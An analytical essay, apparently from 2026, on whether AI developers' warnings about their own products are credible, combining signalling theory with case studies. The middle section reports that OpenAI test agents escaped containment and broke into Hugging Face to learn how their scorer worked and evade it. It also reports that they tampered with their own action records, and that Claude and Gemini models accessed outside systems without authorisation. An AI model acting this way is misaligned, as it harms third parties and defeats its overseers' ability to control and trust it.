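# Why AI developers warn about the risks of their own products, and whether to believe them

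## What have AI developers said about the dangers of their own products?

The people who run the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said since at least 2023 that such systems could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026 several of them went further and said that their industry should slow down. Executives seldom talk this way about what they sell, and within days politicians, investors and rivals had offered explanations ranging from honest fear to a plot against smaller competitors.

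A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose chief executive is Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and is chaired by its co-founder Demis Hassabis. They compete with Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which often charge much less. Jensen Huang's Nvidia makes chips that the American developers use to train their models.

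### The dangers they name

Most of the warnings concern one of the risks listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026): people might lose control of AI systems, criminals or hostile states might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or AI might badly disrupt the economy.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these risks. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the resulting behaviour can differ from what they wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The worry is about a badly aligned model that can work alone for days, break into computers and hide what it is doing; a much less capable one would only be a nuisance. Misuse can happen without any failure of alignment, because a model that does what its user asks could help someone build a biological weapon. Economic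 disruption could happen even if every model worked as intended and nobody misused one.

### Warnings about the future, then about the present

On 22 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They warned of "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and proposed an international authority with powers of inspection, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow in a year, so OpenAI had published the idea of a slowdown more than three years before the uproar over it. Eight days after the post, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety,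 a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

These warnings were about products that did not yet exist. The OpenAI founders said the risks of the systems then on sale seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and they wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold. Amodei thought the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he later wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

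Later warnings described the dangers as nearer. In 2025 Altman described a "larval version" of AI that improves itself. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned in a 38-page essay of civilization-level damage unless governments intervened quickly and well. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for a technology that had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In July Hassabis published a warning that capabilities were outpacing researchers' understanding. He proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

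### Why Amodei changed his mind

By September Amodei had come to support slowing down. He asked developers to limit how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, which he called pacing, but he did not ask for a halt. He sketched a plan with steps ranging from outside evaluators inside each company to agreements between states. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he called critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn something from them about how alignment fails.

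One of Amodei's two reasons was speed. He wrote that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it had become good at helping to build the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement. A model writes code and runs experiments for the team training its successor, the successor does the same work better, and the next round may go faster still. In the full version, humans take no part. OpenAI says that full recursive self-improvement is not happening today, but that its agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, rather than only answering questions) already finish some research tasks that would take skilled people several days (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Amodei feared that the process could become too fast for anyone to understand and control its results.

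As evidence of the acceleration, he cited descriptions by OpenAI and by Anthropic itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar argument six days earlier based on internal results. Insiders do know more about this than the rest of us, so this is also where outsiders have the least evidence to check their claims against.

The second reason is much easier to check because it is an event that happened at a competitor. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It gave a large number of agents a set of hacking problems, a few of which may have been impossible. It allowed some of the agents far more reasoning than its customers get, and it left off the safeguards it puts on public products. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and broke into Hugging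 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The core of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until 20 July, a week after the attack's peak. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

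We do not have to rely on OpenAI alone for all of this. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own technical account in July. OpenAI (2026) also brought in outside reviewers, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, although it asked those two to cover only the week from 7 to 13 July. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, 700 of which went on to join the attack. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would not catch them. Press accounts had mostly described the motive as stealing the answers to the test. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. This behavior is called reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its reward in a way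 its trainers never intended.

The agents' behavior is strong evidence of misalignment in the plain sense of the word, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for it. It is weaker evidence for rogue AI as most people picture it, because the agents were trying to get a passing grade.

Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That follows only if capability keeps increasing while alignment and containment lag behind. OpenAI says that it has since tightened its monitoring and its isolation of models under test. A sceptic might well conclude that the problem was careless testing, which any company can fix without asking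 its rivals to slow down.

Amodei anticipated this objection and wrote, correctly, that similar though milder incidents had happened across the industry. In July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Google denied that this was misalignment and said that the model had stopped each time it recognised that the system was real. So poor containment was common in 2026. It is harder to say how much of the trouble came from uncontrollable technology and how much from what the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence".

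### Who agreed and who did not

The essay appeared in a week when AI safety was already in the news, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning. Within hours, Altman agreed that the industry must control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He added that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Musk wrote "Dario is right"; Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis thought the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

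Zuckerberg did not join them. He wrote on 15 September that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). On this view, customers will prefer AI that they can trust, and a company whose models cause harm will face lawsuits. Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he added. This is a serious argument, and it works best for harms that a court can price and a company can pay for. But lawsuits can take many years to have an effect, as Meta's own history shows. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) notes that only weeks earlier the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that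 it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, by which time both products had been on the market for well over a decade.

Huang told CBS News, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," though he added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a few weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Huang also has a very direct commercial interest. *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (Infobae, 2026) observes that each month's delay in training a model delays chip purchases by a month. Nvidia's shares fell about 3.4% on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. If we discount warnings because the speaker has something to gain, we should discount reassurances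 for the same reason.

That same Monday, President Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at an investors' conference and put the call on speaker. The two agreed not to let a slowdown happen. Trump had already posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry have ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, a fair question that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes at length.

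Trump and Huang were responding to the claim that AI will wipe out humanity, but Amodei's essay did not rest on that claim. People were discussing extinction, and one safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Amodei's most specific forecast was of a hijacked internet and enormous financial costs. Someone could agree with Huang that the world will not end by 2030 and still think Amodei was right to want a slowdown.

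Chinese state media treated the essay as an attack on China. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The charge had some basis, because Amodei had also urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. China Daily said the campaign was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. Neither objection is a denial of the danger. China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on AI risks, and Chinese standards officials have themselves said that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

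On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. No new law followed, and on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, their leaders made another public appeal. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects their statements. Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in charge.

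### How to read them

Trump's question has several possible answers, and the simplest is that the executives mean what they say. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI risk to 2016, years before he had a company to promote. That supports his sincerity but doesn't show that he is right. People can be sincerely mistaken or say true things for selfish reasons, so evidence about their motives has to be judged separately from evidence about the danger.

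A more cynical explanation is that fear helps sell AI, because a product that might take over the internet sounds powerful. Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and China Daily's remark about investors fits this explanation. AI stocks fell after the essay, several of them by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). That counts against the explanation, although a fall in chip makers' shares is weak evidence of how the publicity affected Anthropic.

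Others think the companies want rules because rules would protect them. Trump assumed regulation would ruin the firms that asked for it, but his own advisers suspect it would help them. Vice President Vance said the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which means an industry steering public rules toward its private benefit. Large firms can absorb compliance costs that small ones cannot. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

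Some critics believe in the danger and see the warnings as cover for creating it. Amodei still holds that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). On that view, building something dangerous can seem like a duty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and so pushes its rivals to be careful too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that the company is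 also racing to superintelligence and drawing others along, which is a bad trade-off if its "top" is not safe enough.

These explanations are compatible. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the campaign a "ninja move" and suggested that it might be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy. If Arora is right, asking whether Amodei is sincere is less useful than asking which of his proposals he would still support if they made Anthropic lose its lead.

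## What would make a company's warning about itself believable?

Economists have worked since the 1970s on a general version of this problem, in which one party knows something that another needs to know and might gain by distorting it. How much the listener can learn depends on what the speaker wants, and on whether lying would harm the speaker or be easy to catch.

The economists' models assume that the speaker knows the truth, which is generous to AI executives. Amodei knows far more than the public about what happens inside Anthropic, but nobody knows how dangerous next year's AI models will be. So even an honest warning shows only what he believes.

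### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to offer, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when Rayco does not. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

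According to Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), talk can inform only when speakers who know different things want different responses. We can therefore learn something from a company's request for strict rules on AI if the company would want them only in a world where AI is dangerous. But if it would want them regardless, because they burden its rivals, the request is no evidence of danger.

Most speakers fall somewhere between these cases, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such speakers can convey. In a simple version, the danger from AI can be anything from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants precautions that match the danger, the company always wants 0.1 more than that, and each minds going above its preferred level as much as falling short of it by the same amount. The company cannot credibly report an exact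 figure, because it would always add something and the government would always subtract it.

The company can still credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose the government takes "low" to mean a danger between 0 and 0.3 and "high" to mean one between 0.3 and 1, and sets its precautions at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the danger is 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. If the danger is lower, it prefers the response to "low", and if the danger is higher, it prefers the response to "high". It would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" when the danger is below 0.3 would bring precautions further from the level it wants. If its bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, even these two words stop being credible.

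In this example, "high" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" does. A warning is therefore less precise than a reassurance when it comes from a company that leans towards alarm, and more precise when the company leans the other way. Huang profits from fast AI development, so we learned more from his August remark that labs should pace themselves than from his later reassurance.

Biased speakers can also be credible when they make comparisons. Sobel describes a model in which a speaker can credibly say which of two quantities is larger, even though nobody would believe the speaker's figure for either. By that logic, a company that says it worries more about cyberattacks than job losses may deserve more belief than one that says AI is dangerous.

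Cheap talk can fail even between people who want the same thing. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listeners are then right to ignore those words. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin think that people rarely ignore speakers entirely in practice. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems the right way to treat company warnings too, because if the public decides in advance that every warning is marketing, a company with real bad news will have no way to tell anyone.

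### When a warning costs something

A claim is more believable when making it would leave a liar worse off. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account. In one example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make them more productive, but each unit of it costs the less able workers 1 and the more able workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who got the education would be left with 0.5 (2 minus 1.5), so they do better to skip it and take 1. A more able worker would be left with 1.25 (2 minus 0.75), so they do better to get it. Only the more able workers get the education, so the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more able.

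The employer has to require between 1 and 2 units of education. If it asked for less, everyone would get the education, and if it asked for more, nobody would. Most importantly, the cost of education has to differ between the two groups. Spence calls this the "critical assumption", because without it everyone makes the same choice and the employer can't tell the groups apart.

A warning that lowers a company's value is evidence of sincerity only if insincere executives would have less reason to give it. People who defend the AI companies often overlook this when they argue that executives must mean their warnings because talking down your own product is expensive. Suppose a warning knocks 5% off a company's value and wins it the same favours in Washington whether or not its chief executive believes it. A cynic and a believer would then face the same choice, so we couldn't tell from the warning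 which one the chief executive is.

Holding back a finished model is a better signal. Both executives lose sales, but the one who believes the warning also expects to avoid a disaster that could ruin the company, and so expects to lose less overall by waiting. We still have to know that the company gave up sales during the delay. Meta might have done so during its months of extra work on Muse, or Muse might just not have been ready.

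However costly a signal is, it shows only that the company believes its own warning, which could still be wrong. People who spend their savings on a quack cure sincerely believe in it, even though it doesn't work.

Reputation can also make a warning more believable. Spence built his model for job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty, but he noted that more prominent participants could earn one. AI executives speak in public often, so they could lose credibility if their warnings prove false. But that risk can keep them honest only if their forecasts can be proved wrong. Amodei's botnet forecast has a deadline, unlike most such warnings, but he said only that a swarm "might" manage it.

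### When outsiders can check

When listeners can verify a claim, they don't need to trust the speaker, and they can also learn from silence. Grossman (1981) illustrates this with a box of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, they can count the apples after the sale, and the seller can't get away with lying. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Sellers who understand this disclose the full number, although a seller with an empty box gains nothing by speaking.

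In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyers adopt "extreme skepticism" and treat whatever the salesman leaves out as unfavourable.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Claims must be easy to check, and lying must be impossible. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, and they must agree on what counts as better. Milgrom adds that they must be able to tell when something is missing. He also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts out of many, and finds that the salesman shows them the most favourable ones. Readers of very long corporate safety reports face a similar problem.

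People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Players matched the theory only when they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round, and the public seldom gets such feedback about AI.

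Jin and colleagues also list reasons a firm might stay silent even if buyers aren't gullible. Disclosure may be expensive or invite lawsuits, and a firm can avoid having bad news to disclose by never collecting the data.

How we interpret an AI company's silence should depend on what it wants us to believe. If it wants us to believe that its model is safe but won't publish its tests for dangerous abilities, we should suspect the results. If it gains from alarm and says that its internal evidence is frightening but publishes none of it, we should suspect that the evidence is about as mild as that description allows. We have reason to read Pachocki's remarks about OpenAI's internal results this way. But companies can also have innocent reasons to withhold evidence. A full account of how a model breaks into computers would help other people do the same, so we can't infer much from a company's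 decision not to publish one. A reviewer can partly solve this problem by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing a verdict, as METR and Redwood did for one week of the Hugging Face attack.

When nobody can verify a seller's claim, Grossman suggests a warranty tied to an outcome everyone can observe. A lawyer who cannot prove their skill can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An AI company could likewise back its assurances by accepting liability for any damage its models do. This works poorly for catastrophes, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. It hardly works for warnings at all, because if Amodei warns of a botnet and none appears, he owes nobody anything and can say that the precautions worked.

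### How far a warning should move us

We can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose that before hearing any warning, you think there is a 30% chance that the danger is serious. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, the danger would then be serious in 300 and not in the other 700.

A candid firm warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.2 if it is not, since honest people make mistakes. It therefore warns in 270 of the 300 serious worlds and 140 of the 700 others. If it warns, the probability that the danger is serious is 270 out of 410, or about 66%.

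A self-serving firm warns with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is serious. It warns in 270 cases where the risk is serious and 630 where it isn't. Since 270 out of 900 is 30%, the warning leaves your original estimate unchanged. If you can't tell which kind of firm is speaking and think both equally likely, the warning raises your estimate to about 41%.

| Kind of firm | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Your estimate after a warning | Your estimate after silence |
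|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 66% | 5% |
| Self-serving | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.9 | 0.55 | 41% | 9% |

The inputs are invented, and a reader with a different prior will get different answers. But in real cases too, a self-serving warning gives you no reason to raise or lower your estimate of the risk. Many people who recognize a warning as a sales pitch mistakenly conclude that the product is harmless.

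In the mixed case, a warning such as a chief executive's essay should raise your estimate of the danger and also make you trust the firm less. The self-serving firm warns more often than the candid one, so your confidence that you are dealing with a candid firm falls from 50% to about 31%.

A firm's warnings should reassure us only if it tends to hide real dangers and boast of imaginary ones. If such a firm warned with probability 0.2 when the danger was serious and 0.9 when it was not, a warning would cut our estimate of the chance of serious danger to about 9%. A critic who treats AI developers' warnings as evidence of safety has to show that the developers behave this way, not just that they profit from warning.

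### Bad motives and true claims

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of its source, without examining the claim itself. Palihapitiya may be right that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic, but a hijacked internet would do the same damage whether or not he is. People also commit this fallacy when they accept a claim only because an insider made it.

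Still, the source matters a great deal when we have no other evidence. If Pachocki describes results that we cannot see, we are relying on his word, and his interests affect how much we should trust it. But when Amodei argues that a swarm like July's would do more harm if it were more capable, anyone can examine his reasons, and they would be just as good or bad if Zuckerberg had written them.

Some critics distrust the companies but still take the danger seriously. In Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, who directs that digital rights group, says "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". Greer still wants Congress to treat the technology as dangerous and to take advice from independent experts and the people most affected. This position is consistent as long as the belief in the danger rests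 on something other than the billionaires' word.

### The tobacco comparison

Companies accused of selling something harmful usually deny it or say it is too early to tell. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the growing evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that they chose to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and that "more research is needed" became the industry's refrain. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the publicist John W. Hill, who had persuaded them that funding science would create more doubt than avoiding it. *The science of spin* finds similar behaviour among makers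 of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT, and in American football's handling of brain injuries.

AI developers who talk about catastrophe are doing something very different, which their defenders take as a sign of honesty. Kayser-Bril agrees that it is new but thinks it is a better trick. He argues that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and makes the companies look like the only people who can control what they have built. As evidence of duplicity, he points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. This is a fair criticism of Musk, who started xAI that year, but it doesn't apply to Amodei, who thought at the time that a pause made little sense. Kayser-Bril also wrote that the executives were relying more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, but that was in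 April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Warning that an AI model is dangerous may help sell it, by making it sound like a better model. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, which seems to suggest that frightening the public is bad for business. But nobody thinks a reactor is better because it can melt down, so nuclear companies didn't have the same reason to advertise the danger.

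The bigger weakness in the contrast is timing. Cigarette makers were denying harm their product had already done to customers, who could sue. AI developers mostly warn about models that do not exist yet, and nobody can sue over those. It would be fairer to compare how technology companies respond when accused of harm today, and there they seem much more like other companies. Kayser-Bril reports that in a March 2026 trial over whether social media products were addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. YouTube belongs to Google, and Google's Hassabis wants an outside body to test AI models before release. The same corporation can evidently warn about a future product while disputing the harm from a current one, although different people run the two businesses.

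OpenAI's account of the July attack is a better exception to the tobacco pattern, because it describes real harm done by the company's own models and is embarrassing. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI had less reason to stay silent. The contrast with tobacco counts modestly in the developers' favour, and would count for more if they were equally frank about harms that could land them in court.

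### Four tests

When a particular warning comes along, it is worth asking four questions about it.

1. Does the warning pay the speaker? What matters is whether it would pay just as well if the danger were imaginary. If so, we should give the warning little weight as testimony and look for evidence elsewhere.

2. Do disinterested people agree? In the mixed case above, the warning left us at 41%. If an outsider as reliable as the candid firm then gives the same warning on the basis of separate evidence, the estimate jumps to about 76%. An outsider who is merely repeating the company's figures, or hoping for a job there, adds much less.

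3. Does the speaker bear costs for it? The costs that count are those a cynic would refuse to pay, and that the company would not have paid anyway for ordinary business reasons. They are evidence of sincerity, so they cannot make up for a lack of evidence about the danger.

4. Can outsiders check it? This is the most useful of the four, because a claim that passes needs no trust in anyone's motives. It favours specific claims over grand ones. Outside reviewers could count the agents that attacked Hugging Face and read their messages. They cannot inspect a botnet that does not exist yet, but they can test whether new models are gaining the abilities that Amodei says would make one possible.

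## Do warnings help a company sell, recruit and raise money?

Many critics think AI companies' warnings are advertisements. They reason that a product able to bring down the internet must be very powerful, and that investors and customers will pay for a powerful product. They also think the company that talks most about the danger will look like the safest one to buy from.

### How fear could sell AI

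The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng makes all of these points in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. If your technology can destroy the world, he jokes, "it has to be worth a lot!" He adds that frightening people is an easy way to get attention and can also bring rules that burden competitors. But Ng doesn't think that everyone who spreads such fears is lying. He has seen people make mild remarks about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time, partly because they felt they had to stay consistent. Such people may be sincere, so Ng finds motives hard to guess and prefers to argue about policies.

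John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times in July 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was primarily a public-relations story, part of a campaign that OpenAI had begun in 2019. He argued that when OpenAI says its technology is dangerous, it wants people to hear that the technology is "powerful and worthy of large investments, and privileged regulatory status". But the attack did happen, and the victim disclosed it before OpenAI did, so the public relations can only have been in how OpenAI described it.

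Critics can help a company advertise without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* explains the writer Cory Doctorow's example, the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly offers investors. Meta would like investors to believe it can make people buy almost anything, so a campaigner who warns that Meta controls our minds is repeating its sales pitch.

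The linguist Emily Bender similarly called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in the BBC article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. They resemble the list of side effects in a drug commercial, but companies publish them voluntarily. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI told a story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce it. The public then passed on the scarier version. Readers can check for an omission like this without knowing OpenAI's motives.

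The argument that warnings are advertising is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Warnings about misuse make good advertisements, because a bank will want to test its own defences with a model that can break into almost any computer when asked. But no bank wants a model that ignores its instructions and tampers with the records of what it did, so warnings about loss of control mostly make poor advertisements, unless the buyer expects the company to fix the problem and keep the model as powerful. This weakens the case for reading Amodei's September essay as marketing, because its main example was a swarm of disobedient agents.

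### GPT-2, 2019

The campaign Thickstun describes begins with GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November.

By then, outside researchers had found that people often thought GPT-2's writing was credible, and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* concludes that the only effect was to make people more curious about OpenAI.

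That describes the outcome fairly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, because the company had called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. OpenAI also had no commercial product in 2019, so it can't have been trying to sell one.

OpenAI did need investors. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. We can't tell how much GPT-2's notoriety helped, because GPT-2 wrote so much better than its predecessors that it would probably have impressed Microsoft without any warning. I would count the warning mainly as a mistaken forecast, which is a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement more than its honesty.

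### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was much easier to check. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had, on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple and Amazon, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free usage.

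Altman called it "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to that too, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that people in cybersecurity were calmer about the news than governments were, and that some thought the wider response was overblown.

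The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an AI agent has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already moving quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

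The most careful review of the dispute is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had claimed a leap in two abilities, finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them, and Epoch AI examined each separately.

It combined about fifteen sets of tests on exploiting flaws into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Anthropic supplied some of the scores, but the British institute's results support the same conclusion.

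The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

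Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", so it was largely wrong to dismiss the April announcement as marketing. But the warning was also very good advertising. Companies and governments around the world were soon clamouring for access to Mythos and its rivals, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

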